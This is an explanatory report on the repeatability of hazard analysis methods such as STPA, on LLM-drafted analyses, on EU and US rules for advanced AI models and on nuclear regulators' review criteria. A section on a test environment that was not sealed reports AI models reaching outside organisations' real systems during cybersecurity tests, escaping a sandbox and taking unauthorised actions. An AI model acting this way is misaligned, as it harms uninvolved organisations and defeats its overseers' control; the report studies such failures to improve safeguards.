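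The agreement on the main hazards may not carry over to AI. Engineers have stored ammonia for decades, and the worst possible accident is obvious. Seven teams can also agree that a tank might burst without agreeing on why it would or what to do about it. Lauridsen and colleagues warn in a footnote against extending their finding to accident prevention, because techniques differ greatly in how well they reveal hazards and the measures that would prevent them. The project also left out any detailed analysis of human and managerial factors, which are central to PHASE.

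*Convergence in risk assessment for SEVESO sites* adds that the choice of scenarios depends on each country's approach as well as the analyst. ASSURANCE therefore led to a second project, ARAMIS, which developed a new method.

### Separating the method from the people

The ASSURANCE teams differed in both staff and methods, so their results cannot show how much each contributed. A study of two British hospitals in the same trust kept the method constant. One group from each hospital used FMEA to examine how staff give patients the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin. The groups drew similar maps of the process, with the same five main steps. But according to AHRQ PSNet, a US government website on patient safety, they reached different conclusions about what could fail and how serious it would be. Both groups also missed the kind of failure that staff at the hospitals reported most often.

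There is less evidence on STPA, and the results are not much better. Human factors researchers tested whether people who repeated an STPA would get the same results, and how well their lists of risks matched a reference list. People using STPA identified more risks than people using the two other methods in the study, but STPA's reliability and validity were only weak to moderate. If people can't reliably reproduce their own lists, two competent teams using the same method may also get different results.

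Comparisons between methods often have the opposite weakness, because they assign only one team to each method. In the fertiliser plant study that Leveson describes, both teams included experts with more than ten years' experience of their method and worked only from information available before the plant opened. This was fairer than many earlier comparisons, which set experienced HAZOP teams against STPA beginners, often on very simple systems.

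Both teams found physical failures such as blocked valves. Despite knowing less about the plant, the STPA team also found problems that the HAZOP team had not adequately considered, including missing logic in the automatic controls and a manual command that could conflict with an automatic one. However, a second HAZOP team might have found the valve flaw that the first one missed, and a second STPA team might have overlooked it. The researchers were also not entirely independent, since Leveson developed STPA and John Thomas, who co-wrote the STPA Handbook, appears to have co-written the original study.

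Thomas was also on the team from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research body for power companies, that appeared before a US nuclear safety committee in 2013. EPRI had compared methods for analysing digital controls in nuclear plants because engineers at its member companies wanted more effective methods than the traditional ones. It concluded that no single method could deal with all the hazards of such systems, and suggested combining two. Engineers later did this with STPA and fault tree analysis. The NRC has since written that research independent of STPA's developers has shown it can be more effective than FMEA or fault trees for hazards with systemic causes.

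In the NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems* (2013), EPRI's project manager, Ray Torok, gave a reason why methods produce such different lists. Analysts using FMEA start from the components, so they record many failures that don't affect safety. Analysts using fault trees start from the accident and look only for what could cause it. Torok guessed that using fault trees to focus an FMEA might shrink the analysis from 1,000 pages to 100. Because the two methods start from different places, an FMEA and a fault tree of the same system should overlap only partly, even if both teams do excellent work.

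A better experiment would give each method to several teams. The NRC did this when it tested methods for predicting mistakes by nuclear plant operators. Researchers compared the predictions of nine teams with how real crews performed in a simulator. Because more than one team used each method, the results helped answer questions that an earlier international study had left open. Hazard analysts have nothing quite like the simulator, since nobody has a complete list of a system's hazards, but they could copy the rest of the design.

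### Language models as analysts

Researchers can have a language model repeat an analysis as often as they like, which makes repeatability much easier to study. Models can also do some of the most tedious work. In *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025) calculate that a system with only five components and 20 control actions could have 80 unsafe control actions and 320 loss scenarios.

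In Raeisdanaei and colleagues' software, engineers still define the losses and hazards and draw the control structure. A model then drafts unsafe control actions and loss scenarios, and an engineer rejects the wrong ones and adds others. Raeisdanaei and colleagues report a high degree of accuracy, whereas two earlier studies they cite found that about half or less of the models' output was correct. But they tested their software on an example from the 2018 STPA Handbook, which the model may have seen in training. An engineer reviewing a draft can also spot a wrong entry more easily than a missing one.

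In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Tetteh and colleagues compared models from five companies. Using the same software and instructions, each model analysed an automatic emergency brake, an infusion pump and a drone's landing system. GPT-4o produced an average of 45 unsafe control actions per system and Claude Sonnet 4 produced 183, with the other three in between. The models differed less in the losses they identified. The paper includes four of the models' lists of losses for the emergency brake. Each list has between 7 and 13 losses, and all four include death or injury in a collision, damage to property and harm to the environment.

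Repeated runs of the same model varied much less. Over three runs on the emergency brake, Claude averaged 152 unsafe control actions with a standard deviation of 4, and Llama 3.3 averaged 53 with a standard deviation of about 5. The choice of model clearly mattered more than chance, although runs with similar totals may not have listed the same actions. The five models date from 2024 and 2025, so these figures may not show how thorough newer models would be.

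The spread is surprising because the software makes every model consider all four types of unsafe control action for each control action. For each type, the model must give an example or a reason why it does not apply. But the model also draws the control structure, which determines how many control actions it analyses. A structure with 12 control actions requires 48 entries, while one with 40 requires 160. Much of the difference between models therefore probably arises in the second step of STPA, before the software starts requiring these entries. A standard that required human analysts to consider all four types would have the same limitation.

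Filling every slot is not necessarily a sign of quality. When Claude Opus 4.8 analysed the software itself, it found an unsafe control action for all 156 slots and never answered "not applicable". It may have been thorough, but it may also have filled some slots only because they were there. DeepSeek's model broke off in the middle of eight responses, and the software entered "not applicable" in those slots. The software also logged the failures, but anyone who read only the table could mistake a technical fault for a judgement about safety.

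Each run also produces a manifest, a file that records the model, its settings, the exact command and digital fingerprints of the system description and instructions. A reviewer can use it to tell whether two analyses had the same inputs. The same inputs do not guarantee the same output, because the company hosting the model may change it without notice.

Tetteh and colleagues had good reason to value such records. They had written 29 principles for the software, eight of which concerned its own governance, such as keeping a log of every call to a model. In an early trial, models that analysed the software covered all eight governance topics only when given the full set of principles. When the researchers repeated the trial with fixed settings, the models covered six of the topics with no principles and three with the full set. Further repeats suggested that much of the variation was noise.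 This failed replication, which the researchers reported themselves, is a good reason not to rely on a single run of any such tool.

No safety engineers have independently scored the analyses. The results therefore show how consistent the models are, but not how many of the hazards are real or how many are missing.

### When two entries count as the same

Two analysts rarely describe a hazard in identical words, so someone has to decide which entries match. The first version of Tetteh and colleagues' software compared labels and reported complete disagreement when the same controller had different names in two models. They replaced this with a comparison of words. The software now ignores common words such as "the", divides the number of words two entries share by the number of distinct words across both, and counts them as a match if the result is above 0.4.

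They also tried sentence embeddings, which turn each entry into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The table shows how often the entries of two OpenAI models matched when both analysed the software itself.

| Type of entry | Matches by shared words | Matches by meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Losses | 26% | 87% |
| Hazards | 20% | 71% |
| Controllers | 75% | 79% |
| Unsafe control actions | 22% | 75% |
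| Constraints | 16% | 58% |

The same pairs of analyses look very different or quite similar, depending on the measure. Take an invented example from the sepsis case. "Physician orders blood culture late" and "doctor requests blood culture after delay" mean the same thing, but they share only two of eight different words if "after" is ignored. Their score is 0.25, so the software would not match them. "Physician orders blood culture late" and "physician orders blood culture early" describe opposite mistakes, but they share four of six words and would match with a score of 0.67. A comparison by meaning would probably match the first pair but might also match the second. Tetteh and colleagues treat the results of comparison by meaning as an upper bound.

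The result also depends on the length of the lists, because the software divides the number of matches by the length of the longer list. Lists of 45 and 183 entries could therefore score no more than 25 per cent, even if the longer one contained every entry in the shorter one. A regulator who asked providers to report agreement would have to specify how to calculate it, and someone who knows the system would need to check a sample of the matches.

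### Estimating what both teams missed

Suppose one team finds 40 hazards, another finds 30, and 20 appear on both lists. Together the teams have found 50 different hazards. The 20 shared hazards are 40 per cent of that total, 50 per cent of the longer list and 67 per cent of the shorter one.

The overlap can also give a rough estimate of how many hazards neither team found. Ecologists use a similar calculation, called capture-recapture, to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They mark and release one catch, then see what share of a second catch is marked. Here, the first team found 40 hazards, including 20 of the 30 on the second team's list. If that share is typical, the first team found two-thirds of all the hazards, so there are about 60. The two teams found 50 between them, so both missed about 10. In general, if the teams find *n*₁ and *n*₂ hazards and *m* are on both lists, the estimated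 total is *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*.

The result is very sensitive to the matching, as the table shows for the same two lists.

| Hazards counted as shared | Different hazards found | Estimated total | Estimated number missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60 | 120 | 60 |
| 20 | 50 | 60 | 10 |
| 25 | 45 | 48 | 3 |

Even with perfect matching, the calculation still assumes that the teams work independently and that every hazard is equally easy to find. In practice, both teams tend to find the obvious hazards and miss the obscure ones, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low.

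Shared blind spots have the same effect. Suppose the system has 90 hazards, but 30 of them come from how the company organises its work, and both teams looked only at the software. Their lists could still contain 40 and 30 hazards with 20 in common, and the estimate would still be 60. The teams would have missed 40 hazards, not the 10 that the estimate implies. At the extreme, if a model produced the same 40 hazards twice, the estimate would be 40, which implies that it missed none.

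The estimate can also be too high, for example when a doctor and a software engineer find few of the same hazards because each looks only at the areas they know. A high estimate of missed hazards is therefore a good reason to keep looking, but analysts can't safely stop just because the estimate is low. The formula also counts every hazard equally, even though one that both teams missed could kill someone.

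### Identical lists or the serious hazards

There is some evidence that using several analysts helps. Dallat and Salmon, in *Testing the validity of the Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System*, found that people who used this method performed poorly on their own, but pooling their analyses significantly improved validity. When experts reviewed the apparent false alarms, they concluded that some might be credible risks. A team that kept only the hazards on which most members agreed could therefore discard credible risks. Tetteh and colleagues' software avoids this by showing the engineer where models disagree instead of settling disagreements by vote.

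The benefit of using several analysts depends on how much they differ. If three people each have an even chance of finding any given hazard, and their chances are independent, together they will find seven out of eight hazards on average. But if none of them has worked on a hospital ward, they may all miss a hazard that any nurse would recognise. Language models from different companies could also share the same gaps, because they have learned from much of the same public text.

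For the sepsis program, a useful group might include a nurse, a data engineer and someone who maintains the hospital's database. They should write their lists separately before they meet, so that the most senior person does not steer the others. This costs more than a single analysis, so a standard could require it only where people could die or suffer serious violations of their rights. A regulator could also commission a second analysis to check the first.

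A standard should not aim for identical lists. The Commission wants tests in harmonised standards to be reproducible, and a committee could achieve something similar for hazard analysis by making everyone use the same checklist. Analysts would then agree almost perfectly, but every provider would miss whatever the committee had left out, and an analyst who found something new would make the results look less repeatable.

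Covering the serious hazards is a better goal than producing identical lists. Two teams could word, group and number their entries differently as long as both found the routes to the worst losses. ASSURANCE suggests that this is realistic for a familiar technology. PHASE has not been tested in this way, and its developers concede that results depend on the analyst. To test it, several teams could analyse the same AI system before its release, some with PHASE and some with another method, and researchers could later compare their lists with the incidents that occurred. Lauridsen and colleagues concluded that any attempt to harmonise procedures should be based on this kind of exercise.

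The two hospital groups differed on severity as well as on what could fail, so a standard with this goal would also have to state in advance which losses count as the worst.

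## Whether one procedure can cover general-purpose and changing systems

An STPA begins by defining a system's purpose, losses and boundary. Analysts can agree on the worst losses from a sepsis alarm because everyone knows what the alarm is for. All three are hard to define for a general-purpose model, because it has no single purpose and its next customer may want it for something the developer has not thought of.

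Models also change after release. Suppose a shop uses one to draft email replies to customers, and staff read the drafts before sending them. If the shop later lets the model send the emails itself, the control structure diagram gains an arrow, and analysts can see which new command to examine. But if the developer retrains the model, the diagram stays the same even if the replies get worse, and the shop will only find out through testing or complaints. PHASE tells analysts to keep up with changing capabilities, but someone still has to decide how large a change justifies updating the analysis.

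### Four places to start

Analysts could deal with this in four ways, each of which leaves something out.

| What to analyse | Main advantage | What it leaves uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| Each deployment | The purpose, the users and the surroundings are known | Flaws in training that customers can't see, and people who use a general assistant for whatever they like |
| The developer's own processes | One analysis covers decisions that affect every customer | What hospitals, employers and shops do with the model |
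| Classes of severe harm, such as help with biological weapons | Analysts don't need a list of uses | Smaller harms that happen often, and severe ones missing from the list |
| Changes that could make an earlier analysis wrong | The record stays up to date | Changes that nobody notices, and anything the original analysis missed |

Analysing every deployment from scratch would be wasteful. Rismani and colleagues' analysis of the image case took about 33 hours for three boundaries. At that rate, 10,000 businesses each analysing one use of the same model would need 330,000 hours. If two of the three boundaries were data collection and model development, as in the sepsis case, two-thirds of that time would go on repeating the same analysis of the developer. The developer could do that part once and share its loss scenarios, which would cut the total to about 110,000 hours. But it would have to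 tell customers about weaknesses in its product, which it might not do unless a standard required it.

This division of labour does not help when people use a general assistant directly. The developer is then responsible for the use as well, and it can't list every question people might ask. It could list what the model can do, such as give advice, run code, send messages or spend money, because a model has far fewer kinds of command than uses. That list would be enough to draw a control structure. But whether a command is unsafe depends on the context, and the contexts are as varied as the uses.

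Starting from severe harms avoids much of this difficulty, because analysts can ask how a model might help someone make a biological weapon without knowing what most customers want from it. But the analysis could then completely miss that a recruitment program built on the model unlawfully rejects thousands of people.

### What the rules ask of developers

Current rules for the most advanced models focus mainly on severe harms and on what triggers a new analysis. The EU's AI Act sets separate duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and presumes that a model has such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Providers can meet these duties by following a voluntary code of practice. Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the code's safety and security chapter, which was published in July 2025. The experts who led the drafting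 assumed that the chapter would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

The code combines an open search for risks with a fixed list. Providers compile their own list from five broad types of risk, including risks to public health and fundamental rights, and draw on sources such as incident records and information about similar models. They must also consider four named risks, whatever their own search finds:

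- attacks or accidents involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials;
- loss of human control over a model;
- large-scale cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers.

For each risk, providers write scenarios, model the pathways by which it could arise, and estimate its probability and severity, in words if they prefer. The pathways resemble STPA's loss scenarios, but the code does not name a technique for finding them. It calls for "at least state-of-the-art risk modelling methods" and defines the state of the art as the forefront of the field, beyond best practice. An inspector could hardly enforce this without knowing which method is at the forefront, and there is little evidence on that. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that the existing requirements already leave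 providers considerable discretion, and that their evaluations of biological risk are hard to compare because methods, baselines and reporting formats differ.

The code requires independent evaluators, who must not depend on the provider financially or in any other way, to test the model for each systemic risk. A provider can do without them if the model is at least as safe as one it has already assessed, or if the provider searched early and found nobody qualified. A provider that found nobody must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The code does not require the evaluators to check whether the provider's scenarios left anything out.

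The EU has been able to enforce the underlying duties since 2 August 2026. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million. Its AI Office sent providers the first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler).

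California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, leaves more to the developer. It covers catastrophic risks, meaning that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve certain kinds of behaviour, such as help with weapons of mass destruction or a model evading its developer's control. Large developers must publish and follow a framework that describes how they set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, use third parties to assess risks, and decide when they have modified a model enough to require a new report. The law does not prescribe a method of analysis or specify how much outsiders should examine.

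New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, closely follows California's approach and takes effect in January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California, and creates an oversight office within the state's financial regulator. It does not name a hazard analysis technique either. All three sets of rules therefore leave the choice of method open, as prEN 18228 does, but they give much less detail about the steps in between.

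### When a change calls for a new analysis

The EU code is most useful for handling change. Each provider must explain why it considers the model's risks acceptable and state the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. For example, a provider might write that its explanation holds only if the model never works for more than an hour without human approval. If it later sold a version that worked unattended all night, the explanation would no longer hold, and nobody would need to argue about whether the change was large enough to matter.

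Providers must also update their report if they have reasonable grounds to believe that something else has seriously weakened their case. The code's examples include further training, access to new tools, more computing power for each answer, new ways of building the model into products, and serious incidents or near misses. If providers make such a change deliberately, they must complete the new assessment before releasing the change. They must update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when the model's abilities and behaviour have not changed.

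Small changes are a problem for any rule of this kind. Suppose a standard required a new analysis whenever a model's score on a test of dangerous abilities rose by more than 5 per cent over the previous version. A developer could release ten updates that each raised the score by 4 per cent, for a total rise of 48 per cent, without ever triggering a new analysis. Each new version should therefore be compared with the last one that was fully analysed. The code has a similar requirement for providers that want to skip outside testing. The model they use for comparison must itself have been through the full process, unless it was on the market before the code appeared.

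A developer may also not know about changes its customers make. The shop that let the model send emails did not need the developer's permission, and the developer might learn of the change only from an incident. Incident reports would help fill this gap if they arrived reliably. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the law required a report of a serious 2026 incident involving OpenAI, but may not require reports of future incidents.

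### Developers' frameworks and older methods

Developers' own frameworks also start from severe harms. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) compares the code with several companies' frameworks as of November 2025, including those of OpenAI and Anthropic.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks three risks: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. To be tracked, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or impossible to undo. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had thresholds for weapons of mass destruction and for AI that automates AI research. Both companies rely on accounts of how a harm might occur, but neither document requires the company to produce these accounts with a recognised technique such as STPA.

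The two companies differed more on when to reassess a model. Anthropic required a full assessment once a model was notably more capable than the last one it had fully assessed, which it defined as a fourfold increase in effective computing power or six months' worth of other improvements. OpenAI's rule covers significant changes in how it deploys an existing model, such as major new features, if they make its earlier reports out of date. Anthropic's rule would have covered the ten small updates, and OpenAI's would better cover a new ability to send emails. A standard could easily include both rules.

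Both companies have since done more. *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) describes how OpenAI set out in July where its work matches the European code. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 around regular risk reports, and reviewers from the research organisation METR have examined part of one. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that the reviewers worked from the report alone and that Anthropic could have vetoed publication.

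In *Risk Assessment at AGI Companies*, Koessler and Schuett (2023) recommended that the leading developers use ten techniques from other industries, including scenario analysis, the Delphi technique (in which experts revise their estimates after seeing each other's anonymous answers) and STPA. Three years later, their use is still voluntary.

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos et al., 2025) goes further towards a complete procedure, drawing on industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Developers would look for known risks in the literature and unknown ones through open-ended testing, then model how each could lead to harm. They would also decide how much risk is tolerable and translate that into pairs of thresholds. If a measure of the AI system's dangerous abilities reached a certain level, a measure of the safeguards would have to reach a matching level. This is clearer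 than a general promise to reduce risk, and it does not require a list of the system's uses. But the thresholds' usefulness depends on how well developers have modelled the ways harm could occur, and analysts who think only about released products could leave out harm that occurs while the developer is still testing.

### A test environment that was not sealed

Such harm occurred in 2026. In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models had entered the real systems of outside organisations during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic runs these tests before release to find out what a model can do, so it had left out the safeguards in customers' versions. An outside partner had built all four tests. The test machines were supposed to have no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected.

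Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), its first account of the incidents, names the partner as Irregular and attributes the incidents to a misunderstanding between the two companies over internet access. Neither company knew the connection was open. One incident dated from January and the others from April or later, but Anthropic discovered none of them until July, when it began searching its old records. The two affected organisations it had reached by then had not noticed the incidents either.

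An analysis of deployments would have missed this, because nobody had deployed the models yet. A list of catastrophic harms might have missed it too, since the known damage was far below California's limits. The European code requires providers to assess risks throughout development, but they need to complete the full process only before release, and these tests supplied evidence for the release decision. An analysis of the developer's processes would have been the most likely to cover the tests, provided its boundary included Irregular.

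The losses in such an analysis would include damage to outside organisations, exposure of their data and loss of trust in the company. They would also include the loss of a valid test, because results from a connected machine do not measure what the testers intended. The main hazard is that a model without its usual safeguards can reach systems whose owners have not agreed to take part. The table gives illustrative entries for the next steps, though several of the constraints resemble measures that Anthropic later adopted.

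| Controller | Unsafe control action | Missing feedback | Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| The partner's engineers | They hand over a test environment that still has an internet connection | A test of every possible connection | Someone must verify the isolation before each test begins |
| Anthropic's testing team | It starts a test without knowing what the environment allows | Confirmation from the partner of the actual network settings | Both companies must agree in writing which systems are within the test |
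| Whoever supervises the test | They do not stop a test that has reached outside systems | A live alert when a machine connects to the internet | A monitor must end the test and alert a person |
| Anthropic's management | It leaves partners' tests out of its security programme | Regular reports on how partners run their tests | The programme must cover every place where unreleased models run |

The last two rows matter most. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Anthropic had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. A major security effort in the spring had overlooked tests, especially partners' tests. Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests live but generally reviewed only a sample of records afterwards. Each of the runs in question involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work, so even an alert that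 arrived an hour late would have left time to stop most of it.

In STPA's terms, both companies had a wrong process model. They believed that the machines were sealed, and no feedback could correct that belief. They knew about the hazard, since they had meant to seal the machines, so an analysis that only listed "model reaches the internet" would have added very little. STPA would have been useful at its second step, where analysts draw the feedback paths and would have had to ask how anyone would know that the isolation had failed.

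A provider following the European code might not have asked that question. The code requires providers to define who oversees, owns, monitors and independently checks risk management, and the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) identifies this measure as the one most in need of clarification. The code assigns these duties to managers, operational teams and auditors, but it does not specify who is responsible when the developer and a contractor each assume that the other has checked the network.

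### The advantage of hindsight

Such a table is easy to write after the event. A team working in 2025 might have listed the network check among a hundred other entries, such as stolen models, leaked test questions or a partner's dishonest employee. Analysts using STPA would keep them all, but managers would still have to decide what to fix first. Anthropic observes that a test containing only fictional targets may appear to carry little risk.

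Anthropic's July search missed the January incident, even though the searchers knew exactly what to look for. The search covered about 141,000 test runs but left out the set of records that included the incident. The company found it in August, then widened the search to about 481 million records and found no others as serious. In July it had described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, but by September it had concluded that the models' reasoning and recklessness were also to blame. An analysis based on the July account would have given too little weight to the model as a controller.

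Lessons drawn in hindsight can be narrow. Checking for open connections would have prevented Anthropic's incidents, but not two related cases. In one, OpenAI's models got out of a test environment that was properly sealed but had a flaw nobody knew about. In the other, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, had deliberately given a Claude model internet access, and the model took actions nobody had authorised. The hazard in the analysis above covers all of these cases because it describes a dangerous state rather than one way of reaching it.

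There is better evidence for triggers, because one of them worked without hindsight. The European code lists a serious incident involving a similar model as a reason to update an assessment. OpenAI disclosed its incident on 21 July, which led Anthropic to begin a review on 23 July. Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity tests the same day and had found three incidents of its own by 24 July. But the earliest was by then about six months old, and it might have remained undiscovered for longer if OpenAI had not disclosed its own.

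## What a regulator could verify and the evidence it would need

Anthropic could search its own logs once it knew from another company's disclosure what to look for. A regulator that reviews a hazard analysis before anything has gone wrong has less evidence, because it mostly sees what the company wrote down. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, has studied this problem since 2011, when its office for new reactors asked its researchers how to review hazard analyses of digital safety systems, such as the electronics that shut down a reactor when a reading leaves its safe range.

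Sheron (2015), in *Transmittal of Research Information Letter RIL-1101*, gives two reasons why digital systems are hard to review. In older equipment, an inspector can see from the wires and pipes how the parts depend on each other, but digital connections are less obvious. Digital technology also changes too quickly for anyone to build up a long operating record. AI systems present both difficulties.

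### The NRC's criteria

RIL-1101, published in February 2015, advises the NRC's own reviewers and does not bind companies applying for a licence. Nine outside experts from fields such as space exploration, defence and aviation contributed. It defines a hazard as a potential for harm, and counts only a weakening of the system's safety function as harm.

Its main table pairs ways an analysis can go wrong with conditions that make those errors less likely. The first two columns below condense the NRC's table, and the third applies it to the sepsis alert for premature babies.

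| What the reviewer looks for | What could otherwise go wrong | A question about the sepsis alert |
|---|---|---|
| A suitable method | A technique meant for broken parts misses harm from working parts | Can the method deal with a doctor who misreads an alarm? |
| A competent team | The analysts know too little about the system or the method | Has anyone on the team worked on a neonatal ward? |
| Independent validation | Colleagues share the same assumptions | Did someone with a different background check the analysis? |
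| Adequate controls | The measures would not prevent the hazard | Would training really stop staff ignoring false alarms? |
| Verifiable requirements | A measure is too vague to check | How many hours before clinical suspicion must the alarm sound? |
| Full reach | The analysis leaves out equipment or processes that the system depends on | Does it cover the hospital database and the data collection team? |
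| Control of changes | A change makes earlier findings wrong | Did anyone revisit the analysis after the last retraining? |
| Every control action | The analysts overlook a way in which a command could cause harm | What if the alarm stops before a nurse notices it? |
| Every mode of operation | The analysis covers only normal running | What happens while the program restarts? |

Reviewers can apply some of these criteria more firmly than others. They can easily point out a missing mode of operation, but deciding what is "adequate" or "competent" takes judgement. The NRC's researchers also want analysts to repeat the work until they find no new hazards. That rule is reasonable for a good team, but a tired or badly chosen team would also soon stop finding hazards, even if some remained.

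RIL-1101 lists ten ways a control action can go wrong, compared with STPA's four. The extra ones include a wrong value, an intermittent signal, and one action that interferes with another. Leveson and Thomas could fit most of these into their four types, but a record that is complete under one list could have gaps under the other. A standard would need to specify which list applies before an inspector could say that a record is incomplete.

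The NRC also pays close attention to causes within the organisation. Its examples include managers who put cost and schedule before safety, assessors influenced by the people they assess, and managers who fill a review group with people likely to agree. Staff may keep quiet because colleagues treat anyone who objects as a troublemaker. Information can also get lost between companies, as it did between Anthropic and Irregular. RIL-1101 accepts that analysts can't trace the effects of culture the way they can trace those of a broken valve. A reviewer can still check whether anyone recorded an objection, and whether the people who validated the analysis report to the manager whose deadline depends on it.

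The researchers gave risk figures only for hardware components. They did not need to grade severity, because losing a reactor's safety function always belongs in the worst category. On probability, they argued that engineers can't yet identify all the ways in which poor requirements or a poor development process contribute to a hazard, or how these interact. This is a strong objection to relying on the probability estimates in a European risk management file when the hazard comes from bad design or organisation. But an AI regulator would need to consider severity, because it would review systems whose worst outcomes range from an annoying recommendation to a death, and it would have to decide which to examine first.

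RIL-1101's scope would also need adjusting for AI. It treats any change to an analysed system as the start of a new review, which would be unmanageable if a developer retrained its model every week. It also treats operators as part of the system's surroundings, and gives no basis for judging requirements on how people operate and maintain the equipment. A sepsis alert only helps a baby if someone responds to it properly, so a review of the alert would have to cover the doctors, the nurses and the hospital's rules.

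### Learning to review STPA

Seven years later, there was still little other guidance for reviewers. Rebstock describes modern hazard analysis as a formal way of generating questions, with no guarantee that the questions cover everything or that the answers are right. But reviewers can derive criteria from the plentiful guidance on how to do an analysis. For instance, if a handbook tells analysts to examine every command, a reviewer can check whether they did.

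Rebstock advised the NRC to write its next document about the types of analysis that companies are most likely to submit, rather than about hazard analysis in general. The European approach of leaving the technique open means reviewers need broader training. An authority that accepts STPA, FMEA and HAZOP needs reviewers who understand the typical mistakes in all three, while one that mostly receives STPA can concentrate its training on that.

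The NRC had already begun to train its staff in STPA. *Investigation of the Use of System-Theoretic Process Analysis at the NRC* (Thomas, Birla and colleagues, 2021) describes six seminars, four workshops and a discussion forum, which 59 reviewers, inspectors, researchers and managers attended. In the workshops, random groups of two to eight people analysed two real nuclear systems. Professional teams had overlooked flaws in both systems, and those flaws had led to real events, but the organisers did not tell the groups this. The groups found key flaws, and groups of about four or more people produced the most consistent results.

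This is encouraging for regulators because most participants were new to the method, but it is weaker evidence for STPA itself. The organisers picked systems with known flaws and compared the groups with the original design teams rather than with reviewers using another method on the same documents. John Thomas, who led the project, also co-wrote the STPA Handbook.

The participants said they still had no criteria for judging an analyst's competence, no guidance for reviewing an application based on STPA, and no clear idea of what other evidence they would need. They were most concerned about designs that lack diversity, meaning a backup that works differently from the main system, so that one flaw can't disable both. If a company leaves out such a backup because STPA has supposedly found every significant hazard, a single omission in the analysis could be disastrous. A hospital would take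 a similar risk if it stopped its routine checks for sepsis because it had an alert.

In 2023 the staff tried the method on a digital reactor protection system, using documents mainly from a withdrawn reactor design. Gutierrez, Cook and colleagues (2024) report in *Lessons Learned in Applying Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to a Nuclear Facility* that one team carried out the analysis with a facilitator while a second studied STPA and observed. According to Birla (2024), the teams included people who review licence applications. They planned weekly meetings over five months but concluded that shorter, more intensive training would have worked better.

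The documents were extensive but lacked important information, especially about why operators did what they did. One analyst assumed that operators paused for certain checks before increasing power, but had not found the checks or the reasons for them in the files. A company could therefore send a regulator thousands of pages without giving it enough information to draw the control structure. Gutierrez and colleagues add that the staff had not yet worked out which information a company should submit and which an inspector could examine on site.

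NRC is still researching whether evidence from STPA could replace traditional diversity, and within what limits, according to its web page *Digital Instrumentation and Controls Research*, updated in May 2026. The US nuclear industry's trade association, NEI (2023), has proposed a tiered safety case in which a company would show that its analysis process works and that it carried the process out adequately. NEI has also worked through a hypothetical upgrade of a reactor's protection system to get NRC staff's opinion. After more than a decade, a regulator with its own research office is still deciding how much an STPA can prove, so AI regulators should not expect to settle the question with a checklist.

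### Seven kinds of evidence

The nuclear work and the research on AI tools suggest what an AI regulator should ask for. The middle column of the table lists what the sources propose, and the right-hand column lists additions inferred from the special features of AI.

| Evidence | Proposed in the sources | Inferred for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Scope and version | NRC: the system's boundary, surroundings and assumptions | The exact model, training data, settings and alarm threshold |
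| Control structure | NRC: a record of what depends on what, which someone independent has compared with reality | The names of the users who confirmed the diagram, and the date |
| Unsafe control actions | *Who Analyses the Analyser?*: an entry for every control action and type, with a reason for each exclusion | The same rule for human analysts, and the name of whoever accepted each exclusion |
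| Traceability | NRC: links from hazards to requirements that a third party can verify | Further links to monitoring in use, with the result that would reopen the analysis |
| Competence and dissent | NRC and Rebstock: proof of training and qualifications. NRC: unresolved objections | Experience of the place of use, such as a hospital ward |
| Change history | NRC: a log that keeps every entry, and an analysis of the effects of each change | Retraining and suppliers' updates, including those that the team considered too small to matter |
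| Use of AI tools | *Who Analyses the Analyser?*: the model, its settings, a log of every call and the reasons for overriding a check | The full text of the drafts, and what the engineers changed or rejected |

Assumptions belong in the first row because they are easy to overlook. An analysis of the sepsis alert might assume that a nurse is always close enough to hear it. Once the team writes this down, the hospital can check it during a night shift. The outdated belief about the catalyst at Moerdijk was an assumption of this kind.

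The log is probably the most useful protection against pressure to leave things out. Under the NRC's scheme, anyone involved can enter a concern, and the team records it before deciding whether it is valid. Nobody may delete an entry, and the team can close one only by giving a reason, a date and an authorised signature. A reviewer can therefore read the concerns the team dismissed, which a final report would normally omit. A log with no dismissed concerns would also be a reason to ask questions, since a team that investigates every worry is bound to find some unfounded.

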